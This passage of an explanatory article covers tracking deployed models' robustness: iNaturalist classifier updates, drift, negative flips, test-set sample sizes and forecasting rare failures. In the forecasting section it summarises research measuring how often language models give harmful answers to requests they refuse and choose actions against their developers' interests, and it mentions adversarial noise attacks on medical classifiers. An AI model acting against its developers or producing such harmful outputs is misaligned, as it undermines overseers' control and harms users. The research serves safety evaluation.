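# Tracking the robustness of deployed AI models: rare inputs, class-level assessment and what average accuracy misses

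## What it means to track a deployed model's robustness

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. Its developers train it on one set of examples, test it on others they kept back and, if the results are good enough, deploy it, which means putting it to work for real users. Afterwards, they usually retrain the model on newer data, replace it with a new version or compress it to fit on a phone, while users begin to give it different inputs. Tracking a deployed model's robustness means measuring, through all these changes, whether it still works on the inputs where it used to work, including the unusual ones.

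The usual measure is average accuracy, the share of all test inputs that a model gets right. Developers can easily compute and compare it, but it carries very little information about rare inputs. If one photograph in two hundred shows a rare beetle, a model that fails on all of those photographs loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

### An image classifier in daily use

iNaturalist is a website with several companion apps where people post photographs of plants, animals and fungi and help one another to identify them. An image classifier, a model that assigns each picture a label from a fixed list, suggests names for the photographs. The staff release a new version every month or two. loarie (2024), in *New Computer Vision Model (v2.13) with 1,656 new taxa*, announced one of these on the staff's behalf: version 2.13 had 88,517 labels, up from 86,861, and an average accuracy of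 88.2%, statistically the same as the 88.1% of version 2.12.

Each label, such as mallard or western honey bee, is a class. A slice is a group of inputs that share a feature but need not share a label. Birds in flight, for example, form a slice that includes mallards, gulls and herons. A slice can also lie within a single class. One user, commenting under iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.12) with 1,983 new taxa*, complained that the model in use at the time could not identify mallards in flight. Nobody appears to have checked the complaint, but a model could easily have this fault and still score well on mallards overall, since most people photograph ducks on water. An edge case is a single unusual input, such as one mallard photographed from below at dusk with half its body behind a branch.

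The long tail is the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of real use. According to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, users have uploaded more than 400,000 observations of the honey bee, while a commenter on the post mentions a species with three. The staff train on at most 1,000 photographs of each common species, which keeps the honey bee from dominating the training data but adds no photographs of rare species. The post also reports better results for North America and Europe than for South America and Africa, and attributes this to the number of photographs from each place.

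Class-level assessment means measuring accuracy and robustness separately for each class. Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Finding weak slices that nobody has thought to name is a separate task, called slice discovery. iNaturalist does class-level assessment only in part. Its staff draw 1,000 random photographs for each major group of organisms or region. All of them are "Research Grade", which requires the community to have agreed on the identification, so the test excludes photographs too odd for the community to settle. Even twenty such groups would supply only 20,000 photographs for 88,517 classes, so most species would not appear in the test.

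### When the model changes and when the world changes

A deployed model's accuracy can move because somebody changes the model or because the world around it changes. iNaturalist's classifier has been through both.

An update usually adds classes, and each new class is another label the model can wrongly give to a photograph of an old one. Retraining changes the model even without new classes, because the staff draw a different 1,000 honey bee photographs each time. To measure this effect, iNaturalist trained a second copy of version 2.11 on the same list of labels but a different draw of photographs. The results suggested that runs vary by less than 2%, and the staff concluded that they should distrust any apparent improvement smaller than that. Compression can also change the results. iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates* explained that in 2019 the web version and the smaller mobile version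 came from the same training run but could still give slightly different results, partly because of compression. iNaturalist still simplifies its mobile models. In July 2026 it moved the model inside its new app from version 2.20 straight to 2.30, "slightly simplified for mobile" (iNaturalist, 2026). Two people who photograph the same species may therefore get their answers from different models.

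Drift is change over time in the inputs a model receives or in the right answers to them. The inputs change with the seasons and with people's habits. During Moth Week in July 2026, nearly 50,000 accounts added nearly 350,000 observations to iNaturalist, so the classifier's results on those days presumably depended more than usual on how well it identified moths. Researchers call inputs in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. Drift can make a deployed model's inputs out-of-distribution without anyone intending it.

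Changes in the right answers are less obvious. In a comment on the announcement of version 2.13, a user pointed out that the model still suggested a European species for North American photographs of *Macrolepiota macilenta*, a recently described mushroom. loarie replied that the site had created the new label on 26 April 2024, but the training data dated from 31 March. The right answer had changed between the data export and the model's release, even though the mushrooms looked the same, so version 2.13 was already out of date on this species when it was released.

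A fixed test set is a collection of inputs and their correct answers that developers set aside once and use to test every version of a model. Because the set never changes, any difference between two versions' scores comes from the model. For the same reason, a fixed test set cannot show drift. iNaturalist released no new model between March 2020 and an update in 2021, so a fixed test set would have given the same score throughout that period, even if what people photographed had changed.

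Live traffic, the stream of inputs from real users, mixes the two sources of change. Write A(model, inputs) for the accuracy of a model on a set of inputs. The change that an observer of live traffic measures across an update is then

A(new, now) − A(old, then) = [A(new, now) − A(old, now)] + [A(old, now) − A(old, then)].

The first bracket is the effect of the model change on present inputs, and the second is the effect of drift. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model got 90% of last spring's photographs right and would get 86% of this summer's, while the new model gets 88% of this summer's. The update raised accuracy by two points and drift lowered it by four, so accuracy on live traffic fell by two points, which makes the update look like a mistake. To separate the two effects, the developers need A(old, now), which means keeping the old model, running it on recent inputs and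 obtaining the right answers for them. On iNaturalist the community supplies those answers, but elsewhere somebody usually has to pay for them.

Reports from users are hard to interpret without that middle term. Shortly after the release of version 2.13, a user wrote that the model was identifying many more clams of the species *Mercenaria mercenaria* on the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States as *Rangia cuneata*, a different clam. These photographs are negative flips if the old model got them right and the new one gets them wrong. But the number of misidentified clams would also rise if more people had gone to the beach in May. We can't tell from the comment which happened, or from average accuracy, which changed by no more than a tenth of a point.

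iNaturalist does not use one fixed test set for all its models. loarie agreed with a user that doing so would have advantages, and gave two reasons against it: the difficulty of holding photographs back on a site that changes constantly, and what he called taxonomic drift, as biologists split, merge and rename species between versions. The staff therefore compare each model only with its predecessor. This makes longer series treacherous. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* gives an average accuracy of 90.7%, which is 2.5 points above version 2.13, but for a newly drawn set of photographs and a list of labels longer by 6,241. How much of the 2.5 points is improvement, nobody can work out from the two announcements.

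### Robust to which change?

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance under a stated kind of change in its inputs. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and divides the changes into two families. Adversarial changes are made deliberately to mislead the model. Non-adversarial changes, such as sensor noise, bad weather, different lighting or the passage of time, occur without malice or are simulated by testers.

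Stating the change matters because the law now explicitly requires robustness. Article 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but it specifies no metric or threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises this gap and the standards that should fill it. When the paper was written, the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted described it as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests could establish.

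They propose asking two questions instead. "Robustness of what" concerns the performance measure that has to hold steady. For a filter that selects safe videos for children, it should be precision, the share of selected videos that are safe, even if the filter also rejects some harmless ones. For a system that detects shoplifters, it may be recall, the share of shoplifters it catches, even if it also raises some false alarms. "Robustness to what" concerns the change the system has to withstand.

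Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers to show how far the answers can diverge. Both are convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, and the researchers measured the performance of both by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

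The first classifier distinguishes three subtypes of kidney cancer in images of tissue. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained it on 897 patients from an American archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested it on 249 patients from Aachen in Germany, where its AUROC was 0.960. They then attacked it with faint noise, calculated from the model's internal parameters to mislead it as much as possible. At three increasing strengths of attack, the AUROC fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429, which is worse than guessing. Human observers began to notice the noise only when it was more than a hundred times stronger than in the strongest of these attacks.

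The second classifier detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018), in *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Its AUROC was 0.850 on held-out images from the same hospital and 0.705 on 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health in the United States. The second set came from a different population and different equipment, and nobody had attacked the model.

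A fall in performance on a new population is plausible, but the size of the fall to 0.705 is not a reliable measure of robustness to that population, because the labels changed too. The American labels do not record tuberculosis. They separate normal images from images with any of fourteen abnormalities, including hernia and an enlarged heart, so a model that had learned tuberculosis perfectly would still have scored below 1. The test set from Shenzhen was also small, a tenth of 662 images.

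A regulator could not say which of the two classifiers is more robust, although both were tested for robustness and the results are reported in the same unit. The kidney classifier's score of 0.749 was measured under a medium attack, while the tuberculosis classifier's 0.705 was measured on foreign X-rays. The kidney classifier performed well at an outside hospital, but its performance collapsed under noise that no pathologist would see. We don't know how the tuberculosis classifier would behave under attack.

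Even "robust to attack" is too broad a claim. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that a vision transformer, a newer design, held an AUROC of 0.827 under the strongest of three attacks, and they recommended such models for pathology because of their inherent protection. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports that researchers have since built effective attacks that exploit the mechanism that distinguishes transformers from other designs.

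Many developers never choose a change to test. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* cites a review in which 80% of published studies on diagnosing tuberculosis from X-rays either trained and tested on the same databases or did not comment on their test databases. Developers who do test, and want to repeat the test on later versions, may find that their tool is no longer being updated. Of 28 open-source tools for assessing robustness that Owotogbe and colleagues examined in January 2026, 22 were inactive, meaning their code had not changed for at least 180 days. The median time before a tool became inactive was about three years and five months. An inactive tool may still run, but a team cannot count on it to work with the software of next year's model.

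### Absolute decline and widening gap

"The new model is worse for rare species" can mean two things. In an absolute decline, the newer model scores lower on a group than the older one did. In a widening gap, the score for that group rises, but by less than the scores for other groups. In the invented example below, common species make up 95% of the photographs and rare species 5%.

| | Common species | Rare species | Average accuracy |
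|---|---|---|---|
| Widening gap | 90% → 95% | 60% → 62% | 88.5% → 93.4% |
| Absolute decline | 90% → 95% | 60% → 55% | 88.5% → 93.0% |

The averages after the update differ by less than half a point, well within the variation iNaturalist expects between two runs of the same training. But for somebody who photographs rare species, the update helped a little in the first row, while in the second the model misses identifications it used to make, and a user who had learned when to trust it now trusts it too much.

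Writers on the subject often confuse a gap with a decline, partly because a gap is easier to report. A researcher can measure a gap from a single model, but measuring a decline requires running the same test on an older version too. The size of a gap also depends on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. The first row does not show a decline, but its gap grows from 30 points to 33, which sounds minor, and the error rate on rare species goes from 4 times that on common species to 7.6 times.

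### What kinds of evidence exist

Researchers can prove mathematically that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on a rare group falls, and under which assumptions, but such proofs don't show how often those assumptions hold in practice. Controlled experiments are closer to practice. Researchers change one thing about the training, such as the degree of compression, hold the rest constant, and measure accuracy on every class before and after. These experiments provide the best evidence about causes and can show that accuracy on a class fell in absolute terms, but they usually use research datasets that are tidier than live traffic.

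Other researchers compare many finished models to see whether the more accurate ones are also more robust. These comparisons cover far more models than any experiment could, but the models differ in many ways and most are not successive versions of one product, so the results are better evidence of gaps than of declines. Records of deployed systems are the only evidence of what users received, but they don't separate the effects of model changes from those of drift, and the company that runs the system usually decides what to publish.

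## How average accuracy can rise while rare inputs get worse

The proof that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on rare inputs falls needs little more than multiplication. Average accuracy is what you get by multiplying each class's accuracy by its share of the test inputs and adding up the results. For k classes with shares w and accuracies A,

average accuracy = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ,

where the shares add up to 1. The equation also holds for slices, provided that every input belongs to exactly one of them.

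Suppose 99% of inputs are common and 1% are rare. An update raises accuracy on the common inputs from 90% to 92% and lowers it on the rare ones from 70% to 40%. Average accuracy rises from 89.8% (0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 70) to 91.5% (0.99 × 92 + 0.01 × 40), because the common inputs add 1.98 points and the rare ones subtract only 0.30. Even if the updated model failed on every rare input, the average would still rise to 91.1%.

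The equation uses the test set's shares of common and rare inputs, which may differ from those in real use. In the example, the two models would have the same average accuracy if rare inputs made up 6.25% of the total, because a gain of 2 points on 93.75% of inputs equals a loss of 30 points on 6.25%. Above that share, the old model has the higher average. Drift in the mix of inputs can therefore be enough to make the new model worse on average than the old one, and a team that tests its models in winter may choose the wrong one for a week like iNaturalist's Moth Week.

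Weighting every class equally helps when there are few classes. If the common and rare inputs in the example are two classes, the equally weighted average falls from 80% to 66%. But iNaturalist's version 2.13 had 88,517 classes, so a 30-point fall in one of them would lower the average by only about 0.0003 points.

### Counting the inputs that flip

A change in accuracy is a net figure, since an update corrects some mistakes and introduces others. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured the new mistakes with the negative flip rate (NFR), the share of negative flips among all test inputs:

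NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ].

N is the number of test inputs, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its correct answer, and old(xᵢ) and new(xᵢ) are the two models' answers. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is the opposite case, where the old model was wrong and the new one is right. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

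The table applies this to 10,000 inputs, using the accuracies from the example above. The numbers of flips are invented but consistent with those accuracies.

| | Both right | Old right, new wrong (negative flip) | Old wrong, new right (positive flip) | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common inputs (9,900) | 8,543 | 367 | 565 | 425 |
| Rare inputs (100) | 37 | 33 | 3 | 27 |
| All inputs (10,000) | 8,580 | 400 | 568 | 452 |

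The negative flip rate is 4% overall but 33% among the rare inputs, so a team that computes only the overall rate will miss the problem, just as it would with average accuracy. A group's accuracy has fallen when its negative flips outnumber its positive ones. The rare inputs got worse, with 33 negative flips and 3 positive ones, while the common inputs improved despite 367 negative flips because they had more positive ones.

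Some flips occur even when developers make no deliberate changes. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Each was right on 78.3% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large research collection, but they differed on 10.4% of them. If each model was right on half of the photographs where they differed, replacing one with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips and no change in accuracy.

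When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the photographs were negative flips, which the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong. The net gain of 4.4 points was therefore about 9.3% positive flips, where the new model corrected the old one's mistake, minus 4.9% negative ones. If the two models' mistakes had been independent, these error rates would have produced 18% negative flips. The actual figure is much lower because models trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same photographs.

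Adding classes did more damage. Yan and colleagues trained one model on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and another on all 1,000, then tested both on photographs from the original 500. The error rate rose from 19.30% to 23.65%, and 8.05% of the photographs flipped negatively. iNaturalist risks the same decline on its existing species whenever it adds new ones. A group of separately trained models tended to be uncertain about the photographs that flipped, but uncertainty did not clearly separate these from the rest, so a team can't reliably predict which inputs will flip. Yan and colleagues also developed a way to train models that produces fewer negative flips but slightly more errors overall. Their rates cover all classes together, so we can't tell from them whether rare classes were affected more than others.

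Robustness can flip too. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, defined a robustness negative flip as an input on which the old model withstood attack and the new one does not. The rate is

RNFR = (1/N) × Σ 1[old(xᵢ′) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ″) ≠ yᵢ].

Here xᵢ′ and xᵢ″ are the most damaging alterations of xᵢ, within a fixed size limit, that an attacker could find against the old and new models respectively. The tester has to repeat the attack for each model because an alteration designed to mislead one may not mislead another. Reusing the old attacks would make the new model look safer than it is.

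Angioni and colleagues took seven image classifiers that various research groups had built to resist attack and simulated updates by replacing each model with each of the others. They tested them on 2,000 small photographs from a standard test set with ten classes. Even when the replacement was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the photographs were robustness negative flips, meaning that the old model had resisted the attack and the new one did not. In one pair, the share of photographs on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. The new model resisted the attack on 144 photographs where the old one had failed, but it failed on 126 where the old one had resisted.

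These counts depend on the attack used. "Withstood" means that one strong attack found no harmful alteration. A better attack might have found one, so some of the 126 photographs may have been vulnerable all along.

### Why training can favour the average

Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting it to reduce its average loss, a measure of how far its answers on the training examples are from the right ones. Like average accuracy, average loss weights each group of examples by its share of the total. If 1% of the training examples are rare, reducing the loss on common examples by 0.01 lowers the average by the same amount as reducing the loss on rare ones by 0.99. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes to this averaging the highly undesirable outputs that language models can produce on a small subset of rare inputs, but the paper assumes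 this and doesn't test it.

The answers that give the highest average accuracy are sometimes the worst ones for a rare class. Suppose two species look identical when photographed from above, and 95% of such photographs show the common one. A model that names the rare species at random one time in five will be right on 77% of these photographs, including 20% of those that show the rare species. Further training will push the model towards always naming the common species. It will then be right on 95% of the photographs, but on none that show the rare species. No other answer gives a higher average, so this isn't a fault in the training. A larger model would do no better unless it also had new information, such as where the photographer was standing.

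Most rare inputs can be distinguished from common ones, though, and a large model may have enough capacity to learn both. In that case, the small weight of rare inputs in the loss explains why training does little to preserve accuracy on them, but not why that accuracy would fall from one version to the next. Something else must lower it, and one possible cause is wrong labels in the training data.

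### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Models that are more accurate on in-distribution inputs are usually also more accurate on out-of-distribution inputs, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* how this pattern can reverse, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on out-of-distribution inputs.

Suppose somebody has labelled a photograph of a mallard as a gull. The features that distinguish the two birds can't account for this label, so a model that learns it anyway has to rely on something irrelevant, such as a reflection in one corner. A model that has learned thousands of wrong labels will rely slightly on many irrelevant features. This may do little harm on new photographs from the same source. But if the photographs come from another source, many of those features may change at once, and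 the small effects can add up to a wrong answer.

Sanyal and colleagues proved a theorem about this for linear classifiers with two labels, +1 and −1. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. The theorem assumes that some features, called signal features, are enough to classify every input correctly, and that the rest are irrelevant. The shift from in-distribution to out-of-distribution inputs leaves the signal features unchanged and adds an independent random amount to each irrelevant feature. The amount added to feature i has mean νᵢ, and its deviation from that mean is subgaussian with parameter σ, which means roughly that extreme deviations are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

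Let K be the number of irrelevant features that the trained model uses, and ŵᵢ the weight it gives to each. The theorem has three conditions on the trained model:

1. The size of every one of these K weights lies between τ and M, so the model relies on each irrelevant feature at least a little and on none of them enormously.
2. The change tends to push against the model's weights. In symbols, −Σŵᵢνᵢ / Σ|ŵᵢ| is at least γ, where γ is greater than zero.
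3. The margins are small: for every input that the model labels +1, the total is no more than τγK.

If these hold, then for any input that the model labels +1, the probability that the change reverses the answer is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = (τγK − C)² / (2σ²M²K),

where C is the largest total that the model gives to any input.

The number of irrelevant features, K, matters most here. On average the change lowers the total by at least τγK, which grows in proportion to K, while the random variation around that average grows only with the square root of K. With the invented values τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the theorem guarantees that the change reverses at least 3% of the answers when K = 25, at least 86% when K = 100 and more than 99.9% when K = 400.

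Wrong labels make the first condition likely, though they are not themselves a condition. Sanyal and colleagues proved separately that, under certain assumptions about the noise, a simple linear model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, must give substantial weight to at least one irrelevant feature. The third condition is hard to satisfy for every input, so they also proved a weaker version of the theorem that requires only some of the inputs to have small margins and guarantees correspondingly less damage.

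Their simulations resemble the common practice of updating a model by retraining it on more data. Each input had 300 features, only one of which was a signal. Adding training data raised in-distribution accuracy whether or not some labels were wrong. When some were wrong, however, it also lowered out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels for the model to fit. A team that tested only on data from the usual source would have seen accuracy rise and missed the decline.

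Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs in which the type of object was correlated with the region of the world. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and the models fitted all the noisy labels, models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on out-of-distribution photographs. Without the noise, the two accuracies rose together. They also rose together, though less closely, when the models had not fully fitted the noisy labels, for instance because training ended early.

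So the reversal requires a combination of circumstances, and few developers would knowingly accept that much noise in their labels. Rare inputs are also not necessarily out-of-distribution. A rare duck photographed on a pond, as other ducks are, is still in-distribution. The theorem is relevant to rare inputs whose irrelevant features are unusual too, such as a rare duck against an empty sky.

### How many examples the tail needs

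A test set may contain too few examples of a rare class to show that accuracy on it has fallen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers report a standard error with every score. For a model that gets a share p of n independent examples right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. In a random test set of 10,000 inputs, an average accuracy of 89.8% has a margin of about ±0.6 points. The rare inputs in the earlier example make up only 100 of the 10,000, so their accuracy of 70% has a margin of ±9 points. A class that makes up one input in a thousand would have only ten examples. At 80% accuracy, its margin would be ±25 points, though the formula is unreliable for so small a sample.

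Even these margins are too narrow if the examples are related. For a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large once he accounted for the grouping. Twenty photographs of a rare beetle taken by the same visitor on the same afternoon likewise provide less information than twenty independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A developer who relied on a standard error half its true size would collect a quarter of the examples needed.

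Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. After 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. When the rule is applied to a single class, only trials on that class count, so if the class makes up one input in a thousand, a tester who samples at random needs a thousand times as many inputs.

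Comparing two versions takes more data still. Suppose that accuracy on a class has fallen from 80% to 70%, and that a team tests each version on its own sample of n examples. The team accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). The difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard error of

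√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n) = √(0.37/n).

To meet both requirements, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting 0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.37/n) gives n = 2.80² × 0.37 / 0.10², or about 290 examples per version. If the class makes up one input in a thousand, the team needs about 290,000 random inputs per version, and someone has to check all of them to find the 290 examples.

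Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 examples per version, and therefore more than a million random inputs, while detecting the drop from 70% to 40% in the first example would take only about 40 examples. Ordinary test sets can reveal a large drop in a fairly rare class, but they will usually miss a moderate one in a very rare class. A team that tests thousands of classes will also see some apparent declines that are due to chance.

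### What pairing saves

The team can reduce these numbers by running both versions on the same inputs, which is called pairing. An input that is difficult for one version is usually difficult for the other, so much of the luck in choosing the inputs cancels out. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the measured difference (the square of its standard error) by 2 × Cov/n, where Cov is the covariance of the two models' scores. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing for evaluations in general because it requires no extra resources and makes real differences easier to detect.

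For right-or-wrong answers, the saving depends on the flips. If b is the negative flip rate within the class and c the positive flip rate, then the quantity that replaces 0.37 in the calculation is

(b + c) − (b − c)².

Suppose the fall from 80% to 70% consists of 15% negative and 5% positive flips. The formula gives 0.19, and the team needs about 150 examples. It can test both versions on the same examples, so the total falls from 580 to 150, and the number of random inputs that somebody has to check falls from about 580,000 to 150,000. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, the flip rates would be 24% and 14%, and the formula would give 0.37 again. The team would still need 290 examples, but it could use the same 290 for both versions.

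Pairing requires the team to keep the old model and run it on the new inputs, because two published accuracies are not enough. The team must also do this to separate the effect of an update from the effect of drift.

When a test allows it, developers of language models can measure performance more precisely with the same number of questions by recording the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, instead of whether its answer was right. Miller calculates that this reduces the variance by two thirds for questions of evenly spread difficulty. Developers can also use these probabilities to see that a model is close to a rare failure before it fails.

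### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A language model with many users may receive billions of queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events that never occurred during development are likely to become prominent at that scale. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred such failures. The rule of three is of little practical use here, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence would take three billion trials without a failure.

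In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from a much smaller test. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a harmless answer can occasionally get a harmful one. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can estimate this by repeating the query or, if the behaviour is a specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A query with an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but the probability still shows that it is more dangerous than a query at one in a million.

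The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the relevant one is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. They justify this by an analogy with the way language models improve with more training, and by how well the forecasts work. The procedure has four steps:

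1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. The score that one query in n will exceed is −(log n + b)/a, and reversing the conversion in the second step turns it back into a probability.

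As an invented example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries finds that one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in a thousand has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in the number of queries. On a straight line, it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase. One query in ten thousand would then exceed 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, and one in a hundred thousand would exceed about 1.7%. A user who repeated that last query sixty times would probably get the unwanted answer at least once, even though the test of 1,000 queries may never have produced it.

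This means that a new version of a model can be measurably closer to failure than the old one even when neither version fails its test. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment for the same reason.

To test the forecasts, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 harmful requests that a model should refuse. For four Anthropic models, they used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

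An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large for a method that is usually within one. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than one order must have been off by more than three on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The average error fell from around 2 orders with 100 evaluation queries to around 1.3 with 1,000.

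Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways to give the same information. In a smaller test that counted a wider range of harmful answers, Jones and colleagues correctly forecast 75% of the time that the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. They also forecast how often a model would choose actions against its developers' interests in multiple-choice questions. The average error of these forecasts was 0.05 on the probability scale, but it rose to 0.14 on the questions for which a developer would need a forecast, where no evaluation query had reached a probability of one half.

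The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, so it doesn't account for drift or for attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the ten highest scores are already in the extreme tail, where the straight line applies. The longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues tested covered three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six.

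Schwarzer and Niekum examined what happens when these assumptions fail. If the true tail curves away from the line, the forecast may be too high or too low. The problem is more serious when some kind of input is too rare to appear in the evaluation set but common enough to appear in deployment. The line then describes only the other kinds, and the forecast tends to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

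*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a related forecast, but its test could hardly have exposed this problem. The researchers took 309 harmful queries, each in 25 paraphrases, and randomly assigned 30% of the data to evaluation and 70% to a simulated deployment. The chance that none of a query's paraphrases landed in the evaluation set was only about 1 in 7,500, so almost every kind of query in the simulated deployment had already appeared in the evaluation. The simulated deployment was also little more than twice the size of the evaluation set.

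A better forecasting formula can't make up for missing kinds of input. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs contain little information about its scores on rare ones, nobody can forecast performance on rare inputs from the common ones alone. They therefore trained models to have more predictable tails, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with hidden traps.

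## Controlled experiments on what a change in training does to each class

Average accuracy can, as a matter of arithmetic, rise while accuracy on rare inputs falls, but it takes controlled experiments to show that a real change in training causes this. Researchers usually train each version of the model several times to allow for differences between runs. Most of these experiments test changes that developers make routinely: altering the training images (data augmentation), shrinking the model (compression) and training it to withstand attacks (adversarial training).

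### Data augmentation, where average accuracy rises

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of its images, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. The most widely used method for photographs is Random Resized Crop. Each time a photograph is used in training, the program cuts out a random rectangle and resizes it to a standard size. Developers choose the smallest share of the photograph that the rectangle may cover. At the usual setting of 8%, a photograph labeled "car" may yield a picture of one wheel, which the model is still trained to classify as a car.

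In 2022 Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported that strong cropping raised average accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on some classes by as much as 20%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) examined these losses in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* by training the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and changing only the minimum size of the crops. Average accuracy was 76.8% with strong cropping, where a crop could be as small as 8% of the photograph, and 74.7% with mild cropping, where it had to cover at least 60%. On the 50 classes that strong cropping harmed most, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 53.9%. These classes make up a twentieth of the test, so their loss of 5.2 points lowered the average by only a quarter of a point, while the other 950 classes gained 2.5 points on average.

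The 5.2 points are probably an overestimate. ImageNet's test set has 50 photographs per class, so one photograph changes a class's accuracy by two points, and some classes must have been among the worst 50 partly by chance.

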